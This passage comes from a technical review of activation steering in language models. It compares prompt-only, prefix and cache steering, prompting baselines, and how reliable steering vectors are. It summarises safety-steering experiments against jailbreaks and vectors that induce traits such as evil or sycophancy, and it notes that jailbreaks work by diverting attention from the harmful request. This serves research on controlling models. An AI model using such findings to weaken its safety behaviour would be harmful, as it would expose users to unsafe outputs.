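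AxBench is a benchmark in which the model has to follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scored 1.05, while a vector trained in the same way but added at every token scored 0.92. The differences on two smaller Gemma-2 models were 0.02 and 0.04.

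Bao and colleagues measured how much steering reduces general ability by giving the steered models arithmetic word problems from tinyGSM8K. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with roughly 13 to 21 tokens in the AxBench subsets they used to choose the placement.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, every token steered | Accuracy, PrOSV | Steering score, every token | Steering score, PrOSV |
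|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 | 1.04 |

PrOSV preserved far more accuracy on all three models, but it also steered more effectively only on Qwen2.5-32B. On the Gemma models it steered less, so part of the saving in accuracy may reflect a weaker intervention. Four steered tokens are a much smaller share of a 1,000-token prompt than of a 20-token one. The task is also unusually harsh because it forces an unrelated concept into a calculation. A vector for politeness or caution might do less damage.

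Bao and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in steering computation, which matters only where the steering code itself is slow. The choice of which tokens to steer may matter more to an operator with a prefix cache. Steering the first two tokens affects the cache for the whole prompt, so steered and unsteered requests can't share it. Steering only the last four tokens would avoid most of this problem. In a test with ten concepts per model, steering the last four scored 0.69 against 0.70 for the mixed placement on Gemma-2-2B, 0.77 against 0.92 on Gemma-2-9B, and 1.08 against 1.16 on Qwen2.5-32B.

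### Steering the first few positions

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start steering at the final token of the prompt and stop after a fixed number of positions. The shortest version of this prefix steering changes only one token's hidden state at one layer.

Their main test of duration used OLMo 3 7B. They built a safety vector as a difference of means from 100 benign and 100 harmful texts, then measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests from HarmBench and how many questions it got right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They used the same layer and vector for every duration but chose the strength separately for each. On separate tuning examples, they compared four strengths, spaced by factors of ten, and picked the one that gave the most safe responses while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered exam score.

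Steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety effect of steering every token and lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Extending the prefix made the model somewhat safer but reduced accuracy further. Increasing the steering strength could partly make up for a shorter prefix, but when every token was steered, it added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy. Since the available strengths were a factor of ten apart, a finer search might narrow the gap between short and full steering. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the safety score doesn't measure how often the vector would make the model refuse harmless ones.

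The pattern was similar across four models and five tasks, though steering every token gave stronger control in some cases. Two tasks asked for a particular format in the last line of a mathematics answer. Steering that ended within one or five positions still influenced that line, even though all the reasoning came in between.

Zhu and Zhu also worked out how much stronger a single push has to be to replace many weak ones. For one attention head and one later token, the matching strength is

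β = λ × (attention to all steered positions) / (attention to the single position)

where λ is the strength used at every position. Suppose a later token gives 40% of its attention to the steered positions together and 5% to the last prompt token. A strength of 0.1 everywhere then corresponds to 0.1 × 0.40/0.05 = 0.8 at the last prompt token alone. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, and other heads and tokens have different weights. So the formula explains the trade-off between strength and duration, but an operator still has to find the strength by testing.

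Zhu and Zhu's result is in some tension with that of Bao and colleagues, who found that vectors made for steering every token can't simply be reused on the prompt alone. They point out that the two kinds of steering have different best directions and that the strength would need to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength again for each duration, and their tasks were mostly broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness, whereas AxBench covers hundreds of specific concepts. Either difference might explain why an ordinary difference of means was enough for Zhu and Zhu.

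### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, skip the residual stream and change the stored keys and values themselves. After the model has read the prompt, the software makes one edit at a single position in every layer:

K' = K + c_K S_K

V' = V + c_V S_V

K and V are the stored key and value, S_K and S_V are the steering vectors for that layer, and c_K and c_V are their separate strengths. To get small models to reason step by step, the team took the vectors from the average difference between prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answer.

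By the time the last prompt token's key and value are in the cache, the model has already used them to predict the first word of the answer, so an edit would be too late to affect it. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt and edit the cache entry before it.

Editing every layer in this way is safer than adding a vector to the residual stream at every layer. A shift to the residual stream at layer 5 carries into layer 6, where the software adds another, so the shifts accumulate through the layers, and this happens again at the next token. Editing a stored key at layer 5 doesn't change the stored key at layer 6 for the same token, so the edits don't accumulate within that token. They still affect every later token that attends to that position.

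On an H100 GPU with one request at a time, cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, while ordinary activation steering took about 15. Part of that gap probably comes from the steering code, since the faster serving tools add little overhead. Answers also became longer, as intended. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose from 122 to 291 tokens, so a complete answer took more than twice as long.

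Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, cache steering was more accurate than the unsteered model in 20 of 24 comparisons when the software always took the most likely token, but in only 14 of 24 when it sampled. On the full GSM8K set of arithmetic problems, it did better in one of the six comparisons with sampling, by 0.17 points. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between sampled runs, so the team's description of the improvement as consistent is too generous.

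### How a brief push can last

A brief intervention changes both the cache and the generated text, as a steered first answer does in a longer conversation, and either change could prolong the effect after steering stops. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse. A model that has already written "Sorry" is likely to refuse even if its hidden states are otherwise normal.

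Zhu and Zhu leave open how much each route contributes. One could test this by keeping the first steered words, recomputing the cache without steering, and letting the model continue. If the behaviour persisted, the words would be enough to sustain it. The formatting results are harder to explain by the opening words alone, though steering could also have changed the wording of the reasoning.

A short intervention probably preserves general ability for a related reason. Steering every token pushes the hidden state in the same direction throughout the response, even in the middle of a calculation, whether or not the push is useful there. After a brief intervention, the model computes the remaining tokens without the added vector, so steering affects them only through the altered context.

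One-off methods are more vulnerable than steering at every token when a busy server has to rebuild a request's cache. A cache edit is lost unless the software reapplies it, whereas steering at every token would at least keep acting on new tokens.

### Predicting whether a strength will work

If the start of an answer largely determines how it turns out, a bad steering setting should be recognisable early. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* with 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as a success, as understeered (the concept is missing) or as oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense). With difference-of-means vectors, only 16% to 22% of answers succeeded. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between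 concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates up to six tokens with steering on, then runs the same tokens through the model with steering off. It compares the hidden states from the two runs at several layers and passes the results to a set of decision trees, which predict whether the answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered. For difference-of-means vectors, the F1 score averaged over these outcomes was about 0.8 for concepts in the training data and 0.72 for new ones. SteerBoost recognised 87% to 93% of oversteered answers, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for understeered. Over 75% of the predictive information, as measured by the trees' own importance scores, came from the first two tokens.

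Fan and colleagues then used SteerBoost to rank all the candidate strengths for each prompt. The software generated full answers for up to 20 of them in that order, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every candidate, while generating about 11% as many tokens. That saves a lot of computation when tuning a vector in advance, but it would still be slow for live traffic, because a request might need several complete answers and a judge to check each one.

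### What each method adds to the record

With a fixed vector, the operating point and the details of the run are enough to reproduce an answer. Reproducing one that involved a trigger or a short intervention takes more information, some of it about other models.

| Method | Additional items to record |
|---|---|
| CAST, by Lee and colleagues | Condition vector, checking layer, threshold, comparison direction, any squashing function |
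| Layer selection, by Nelwan and Wicaksono | Embedding model and its version, the compression to 25 numbers, ranking network, answer classifier, six constants that control when to stop |
| PrOSV, by Bao and colleagues | Trained vector and strength, how many tokens to steer at each end of the prompt |
| Prefix steering, by Zhu and Zhu | Number of steered positions, the strength chosen for that duration |
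| Cache steering, by Belitsky and colleagues | Key and value vectors for every layer, two strengths, edited position, appended token |
| SteerBoost, by Fan and colleagues | Decision trees, candidate strengths, number of trial tokens, judge model and its instructions |

The chat template matters more when fewer tokens are steered. If a software update adds a line break at the end of the template, steering at every token barely changes, but single-token prefix steering acts on a different token.

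With a fixed vector, a tiny rounding difference in the hidden state usually stays tiny, but with a threshold it can switch steering on or off. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steers at a similarity of 0.0479 but not at 0.0481. Neighbouring values in this range are about 0.00024 apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, so rounding alone could reverse the decision for a borderline prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono saw a similar problem when they repeated their brute-force search with the same settings. 3.0% of the selected layer sets changed, because several sets were almost equally good. The alignment results stayed the same, so they recommend comparing the size of the effect rather than the exact layers. They did not measure how much their trained components depend on the random seed or the prompt template.

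Rebuilding also takes more work, because a condition vector made from new examples needs a new threshold, and a retrained ranking network may select different layers. For reruns, an operator can avoid much of the difficulty by logging whether the trigger fired, at which token, and with which layers and strength. An engineer can then replay the answer with those choices fixed, even if the trigger would behave differently the second time.

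## Steering compared with prompting: head-to-head experiments

Asking for a behaviour in the system prompt is usually simpler than steering a model towards it. In most published comparisons, a prompt does about as well as a difference-of-means vector when the target behaviour is broad, and far better when it is specific. Vectors trained by gradient descent come closer to matching prompts, and a few now outscore them on some tests. Almost all of these experiments measure how strongly each method controls behaviour, but very few measure whether either method gives the same result each time.

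### What each method keeps fixed

An operator can store both prompts and steering vectors exactly. Two versions of a prompt can be compared letter by letter, and the same words can be sent to any model. However, a prompt's effect depends on its wording and on everything else in the context, and the model may drift away from it over many turns. A steering vector needs no wording when it runs, but its numbers come from one checkpoint and layer. It may also work in a closely related model, such as the base version of the same model, but a model with a residual stream of a different width can use it only after a conversion.

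Inside the model, the prompt is the less constant of the two. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe a prompt as if it were a form of steering. They take an answer that the model wrote under an instruction and run that same answer through the model twice, with and without the instruction in the prompt. At each token i of the answer, the prompt's push is

Δ_i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it)

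An ordinary steering vector added at one layer changes the activations there by the same amount, αv, at every token. The effect of a fixed prompt varies from token to token, because the model recomputes it from the context. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the instructions changed the activations at layer 16 strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

Prompt wording still matters when someone builds a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports on vectors built with seven types of prompt, using 250 training samples for each. The vectors pointed in different directions, but their average effects were similar and no prompt type was consistently better. An operator who saves only the vector file would lack the prompt wording needed to rebuild the same direction.

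### AxBench and the vectors that followed

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Bao and colleagues later used to test prompt-only steering. It uses 500 concepts in each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models). For each concept, Wu and colleagues built vectors from 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that didn't. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and this instruction came before the user's request.

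The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that expresses the concept fluently but ignores the question scores 0.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
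|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so a model's prompting scores differ between its two columns only because the columns use different concepts. ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent to both detect a concept and produce it. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model at layer 10, but not on the larger model, which follows written instructions much better.

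The choice of steering strength favoured the vectors. The team tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the best on five requests and tested it on five others, but used the prompt as first written. But the training texts may have disadvantaged the difference of means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the others in reply to independently chosen requests. Some of the difference between the two averages may therefore reflect which model wrote the texts and what they were about. Closely matched contrast pairs would remove most of that, so 0.239 is probably a low estimate of what the method can achieve.

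Better training has since closed much of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a fixed vector to reproduce the activation changes that a prompt causes, and at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.903 with the same one-line addition. Their more flexible method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), also learns how strongly to steer each token:

h' = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v

Here w is a second learned vector and b is a learned number. If h · w + b is negative, the method does not steer that token. Applied at every layer, PSR scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for the prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, PSR scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for the prompt, but its answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

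Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the results of sparse autoencoders by selecting and labelling the features with a supervised procedure, and got close to AxBench's result for LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original experiment, so this supports autoencoders against the other baselines more than against prompting.

The ranking also depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a single steering vector, added at one layer, that scores 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than difference of means on AxBench. Prompting still scores higher than the new vector on AxBench, but the vector beats prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The target in AxBench is a named topic, which is easy to put into words. A shift in personality may be harder to describe in an instruction,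 or easier to capture with one vector.

In their personality experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text, a control that most comparisons lack. They then compared how strongly each text showed the trait, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures are averages over three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
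|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed vectors trained the same way, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |

At equal coherence, the ordinary vector has roughly a third to a half of the prompt's effect. Better training and more layers close most of the gap, even though the steering is still the same at every token. The trained vectors still depend on prompting, because their training data came from answers the model gave to prompts. They also require one array per layer, and the record of the operating point should include all of them.

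### How specific the target is

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that separates the broad and narrow concepts that AxBench mixes. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. In personality, for example, a level 1 target is to express autonomy, the level 2 target is to express it by describing choices as one's own, and the level 3 target is to include the word "self-authored".

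There are eight concepts for each domain and level, 72 in all. Each has 70 training pairs, 5 validation pairs for choosing the steering strength, and 30 test questions. The two answers in a pair differ in as few words as possible, so the data is much closer to the usual contrast pairs than AxBench's is. The team also rewrote the questions so that they didn't hint at the concept. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

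On Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged 3.10, difference of means 1.98, and RePS, a vector trained to favour the matching answer over the other one, 2.56. The unsteered model scored 0.81. Averaging the three domains in the published table gives the scores by level:

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
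| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The running text of the paper gives somewhat different averages for levels 1 and 3, which don't match its table, but the pattern is the same.)

At level 1, prompting, difference of means and RePS score almost the same. At level 3, difference of means has almost no effect, and RePS loses more than a third of its level 1 score. Both steering methods also drop sharply on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where difference of means scores about 0.15 and RePS about 1.0 at level 3, while prompting stays at about 2.7 or higher.

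One plausible reason is that a rare word has to appear once, in a place where it fits, but constant steering pushes towards the word at every position. If the push is too weak, the word never becomes the most likely choice, and if it is strong enough, it may keep making the word more likely after the model has used it. With a prompt, the model can retrieve the word from the context when it is useful.

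The prompts needed no training data, and adding three worked examples helped on Qwen and Llama but made little difference on Gemma. A vector for a level 1 target needed up to 70 pairs to do equally well. The benchmark covers only single questions and single concepts, not conversations or several targets at once. A judge model assigns the scores, and it may give too much or too little credit for exact wording.

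### Adding a vector to an instruction

An operator can combine steering with prompting. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built vectors for instructions such as "answer in lowercase" or "use valid JSON" and tested them with and without the written instruction.

Each vector is a difference of means between the same requests with and without the instruction. Scaled to length 1, it gives a direction u. For format instructions, the strength is different at every token:

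c = z − h · u

Here z is the average value of h · u for requests that contain the instruction. If z is 8 and the current state has h · u = 3, the software adds 5u. If h · u is already 8, it adds nothing, whereas a fixed addition would add the same vector in both cases.

Without the written instruction, the four models satisfied the format about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to roughly 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, they did so 60% to 90% of the time, and adding the vector clearly improved two of the four models further. Heyman and Vandeputte later reran the format test with the published code and added their own single-layer PSR vectors. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed in their runs.

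| Control | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Vector by Stolfo and colleagues | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| PSR vector | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and vector by Stolfo and colleagues | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Instruction and PSR vector | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

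The written instruction beats the PSR vector alone on three of the four models, and combining the two beats the instruction on all four. The combination lowers coherence by 0.2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The vectors are weaker partly because a single direction can't represent an instruction's argument. Five of the twelve instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write. A vector for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify that number, so the operator would have to build a separate vector for each one.

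The rerun also tests reproducibility on a small scale. For the original vectors without a written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues reported 30.1% on Gemma-2-2B and 14.1% on Mistral-7B, while the rerun gave 39.1% and 19.8%. The figures for the other two models agreed to within two points. Both teams always took the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the larger gaps. Differences in software or in how the teams averaged over instruction types might explain them.

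Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering combined with prompting on writing summaries. They steered 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, simple language and toxicity. Each vector was a difference of means from 100 contrastive samples. For the prompt version, they added to the summary request a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the property.

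The following results are for Llama 1B on news articles. Sentiment scores range from −1 to 1, a lower readability score means simpler language, and the ± figures are presumably standard deviations over the articles.

| Control | Topic | Sentiment | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 ± 0.5 | 6.00 ± 2.7 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 ± 0.4 | 5.00 ± 2.1 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.5 | 4.94 ± 2.8 |
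| Vector, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 ± 0.1 | 5.40 ± 5.7 |

At strength 1, the vector had about as much effect as the prompt. At strength 2, it shifted topic and sentiment much further than the prompt could, but it simplified the language less, and much less consistently, than at strength 1. Above 2, summaries deteriorated in every model. They first included invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that the article didn't report, and at still higher strengths repeated the same few words. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

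Braun and colleagues found prompting weaker than steering mainly in small models, although the abstract describes it as the weaker form of control. The two methods were on a par in larger models, because prompting improves more with size. Combining them worked best throughout. On Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment by about 0.5, while the same shift with the vector alone took a strength of about 1.5. The lower strength leaves more room before the text starts to break down. However, a strength tuned under a neutral prompt is too high once someone adds an instruction with the same aim, so the operating point includes the prompt as well as the strength.

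### VERS against a request to be brief

Reasoning models often check their work again and again before they answer. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a vector to cut this short in Qwen3-1.7B and compared it with simply asking for a concise solution. VERS doesn't start from a large set of contrast pairs. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other turns such a description back into an activation. The vector comes from one correct solution to a competition problem:

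1. Find the 35 places in the solution where the next paragraph opens with a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But", and record the state at layer 20.
2. Have the first model describe each state. The last paragraph of the description predicts what the text will do next.
3. Replace that paragraph with a fixed one predicting that the solution will carry on.
4. Have the second model turn both descriptions back into activations, and subtract the original from the edited one.
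5. Scale the 35 differences to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1. Call it N.

During generation, the rule is

h' = h + α|h|N

where |h| is the length of the current state. With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the state itself. A push of that size at every token would probably ruin the text, but VERS adds it only at paragraph breaks inside the reasoning, from the 256th generated token onwards. Random vectors of the same length, added on the same schedule, didn't shorten the output.

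The system prompt tested against steering added two sentences: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." Vitenko drew four samples per question and compared both methods with the unmodified model. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Questions | Tokens saved, VERS | Tokens saved, prompt | Accuracy change, VERS | Accuracy change, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,319 of GSM8K | 45.8% | 34.9% | −0.82 | −0.09 |
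| The 997 the model had always solved before | 42.6% | 36.6% | −1.03 | −0.98 |
| The other 322 | 51.0% | 32.1% | −0.16 | +2.64 |
| MATH-500, a harder set | 31.3% | 23.9% | −3.05 | −1.75 |

VERS saves more tokens than the prompt in every row. On the easy questions, it loses about as much accuracy as the prompt does, and its token saving is only six points larger. On the 322 harder questions, the prompt made the model more accurate, and VERS scored 2.8 points lower than the prompt (95% interval 0.2 to 5.4). The vector steers against doubt at every eligible paragraph break, whether or not a check is needed. With the prompt, the model can still check. On MATH-500, the prompt removed 29% of the paragraphs expressing doubt, compared with 89% for VERS.

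Vitenko chose the strength and starting point of VERS on several hundred development questions and then froze them, but reports only one wording of the prompt. A search over instructions of similar length might have found one that saves more tokens or loses less accuracy. The prompt is also far easier to make, since VERS required training two extra models on roughly 900,000 text positions. Vitenko found that the finished vector could be mapped onto larger Qwen3 models, so this training need not be repeated for each one.

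### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter results a lot, as advocates of steering often argue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LF-Steering*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the same questions in several paraphrases. On RobustBOOLQ, a set of yes/no questions, its accuracy averaged 46.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.55 points between paraphrases.

Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a finer measure, how much a prompt edit changes the log-probability of an answer, for 11 models on four multiple-choice datasets. The edits include paraphrases, typing errors and spelling changes, and some are as small as calling the assistant "useful" instead of "helpful".

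Yang and colleagues used steering to reduce this variation. They first found the layer whose states best predicted whether two paraphrases would get consistent answers. A sparse autoencoder then split that layer's 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, keeping the 192 most active for each text. They took 500 pairs of paraphrases where the model answered only one wording correctly, and picked the features that differed most between the two wordings. When one of these features is active in a new request, the software increases it by its average difference. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between paraphrases.

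| Method | RobustBOOLQ | RobustSST2 | RobustMRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.40 ± 10.55 | 85.66 ± 4.88 | 67.15 ± 5.36 |
| Activation Addition, one pair | 55.70 ± 11.63 | 89.44 ± 4.51 | 49.50 ± 17.44 |
| CAA | 53.90 ± 9.58 | 86.46 ± 4.71 | 68.38 ± 4.77 |
| LF-Steering | 66.40 ± 3.39 | 90.13 ± 3.14 | 68.38 ± 4.41 |

LF-Steering cut the spread by two thirds on the first dataset and by less on the others. Another steering method, Activation Addition, more than tripled the spread on RobustMRPC. The unsteered score on RobustBOOLQ was worse than guessing, which suggests that some wordings led the model to answer in an unusable form. Specifying the form of the answer in the prompt might have fixed that too, but the main comparison includes only other steering methods. LF-Steering's formula is also puzzling because it averages the sizes of the differences and drops their signs, so it doesn't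 distinguish features that were stronger in right answers from those stronger in wrong ones.

A vector's effect can also change when the surrounding prompt does, as Tan and colleagues found when they inserted new instructions. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports a milder test, in which vectors built under one instruction template were applied under paraphrases of it. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall benefit survived with some noise, but the best steering strength varied with the wording. An operator who has fixed the strength would not get the benefit of choosing it again for each wording.

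### Whether vectors are more reproducible than prompts

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for the claim that steering is more robust than prompting. The paper tests Gemma-2-9B-it on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests that includes 48 kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safety training). The model answered safely 70.4% of the time without any intervention, 78.7% with the better of two safety prompts, 91.5% with CAA and 95.8% with the paper's own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to clean up the steering vector.

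To make the comparison fairer, Wang and colleagues turned a safety prompt directly into vectors. They recorded the activations at a space character following the prompt and subtracted those for a space on its own. The resulting vectors also defended the model much better than the prompt itself. They found that the model paid more attention to the harmful part of the request under steering, which fits the idea that a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from that part.

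This is good evidence that a vector holds up better against a user who is trying to defeat it, which is a special case of stability across settings. The experiment doesn't show that a vector gives more consistent results on ordinary requests, or that a rebuilt vector would give the same protection. The paper's best method also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 71.7%, while the better safety prompt lowered it by less than one point.

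An operator can freeze a system prompt as easily as a steering vector, and neither file will then change. The usual argument that steering is more reproducible overlooks this, because it compares a reworded prompt with an unchanged vector. Rewording a prompt is comparable to rebuilding a vector from different contrast pairs, since both steps involve arbitrary choices. Once the prompt and the vector are frozen, the relevant comparison is how much their effects change with new requests and other text in the context.

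Vitenko's data allow one small comparison of reproducibility. He ran both VERS and the concision prompt twice on the 997 easier GSM8K questions, with random sampling. VERS saved 42.9% of tokens in one run and 42.6% in the other, and the prompt saved 37.0% and 36.6%. The accuracy changes differed between runs by 0.25 points for VERS and 0.43 for the prompt. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but there is no sign here that either method's average is harder to reproduce.

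None of these studies compares how much the results of steering and prompting vary across random seeds and paraphrases, and a search found no other study that does. The common claim that vectors are more reproducible than prompts has therefore not been tested this way.

The experiment would not be hard to run. For one behaviour, a team could collect ten independently written instructions and build ten vectors from separately written contrast pairs. It would test all twenty on the same requests with the same seeds, and report separately how much the results vary with the seed, the request, and the choice of instruction or vector. The team would first have to match the two methods for average effect and text quality, because scores vary less when their average is near the end of the scale. In the summarisation results, the spread in sentiment fell from 0.5 to 0.1 when the steering strength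 doubled, but by then the average was 0.79 out of a possible 1.

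## How much the effect varies between inputs and between rebuilt vectors

Most published steering results are averages over hundreds of test questions. The average can be easy to reproduce even when the vector moves a third of the answers the wrong way. Rebuilding the vector from new examples adds variation, because the new vector can have the same average effect but fail on different inputs.

### Steerability as a slope

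Tan and colleagues introduced a measure of how much a vector does on a single input. Their test questions have two possible answers. The measure starts from the model's final scores (logits) for the two answers:

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

An input's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that input. A made-up example with three inputs and three strengths shows what happens to such inputs when the results are averaged.

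| Input | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A line through the averages has a slope of 0.6, which is also the average of the three slopes. If a team reports only this number, readers can't tell that input 3 went the wrong way.

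A steering vector's average effect can look very reproducible even when the vector works in the wrong direction on many inputs. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the target answer by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between inputs. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the vector lowers that probability for 34% of inputs, and lowers it by at least 0.15 for 16%. Yet with 500 test questions the standard error of the average is only 0.011, so a repeat on 500 new questions would usually give an average between 0.08 and 0.12.

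A wrong-way shift doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the target answer (out of the two) drops only from 99.3% to 98.2%. The share of wrong-way inputs is therefore an upper limit on how often steering makes a right answer wrong.

### Wrong-way effects in 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues tested CAA vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test the personality and attitudes of AI assistants. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it.

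Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. The steerability values clustered around a single peak where steering worked well, as with one of the corrigibility datasets, but often formed two separate groups where it worked badly. In a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards, for example, the average falls between two groups and describes neither well.

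Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The vector often worked better when the target answer was option B than when it was option A, or the reverse, depending on the dataset. Steering also tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". Tan and colleagues had already randomised which letter and which word stood for the behaviour. This keeps the average difference between A and B out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector in both cases. They call this unequal response steerability bias. It explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

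This bias would not affect a chat assistant writing free text, which has no option letters. But other features of a request could cause a similar bias, and they would be harder to find because nobody has labelled them.

A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model will probably also be hard to steer in another. The two models' steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The search found the same best layer for the worst datasets as for the others, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

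### Rebuilding a vector with different prompts

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether CAA's unreliability comes from the way it presents its examples and could be fixed with better prompts. They used 36 of the datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their prompts had three optional parts: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer letter already filled in, as in the original CAA recipe. Including at least one of these parts gives seven prompt types.

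All seven prompts helped about equally on average, but with each one, steering moved between 29% and 43% of test inputs the wrong way. That share varied far more between datasets, from 3% to 50%.

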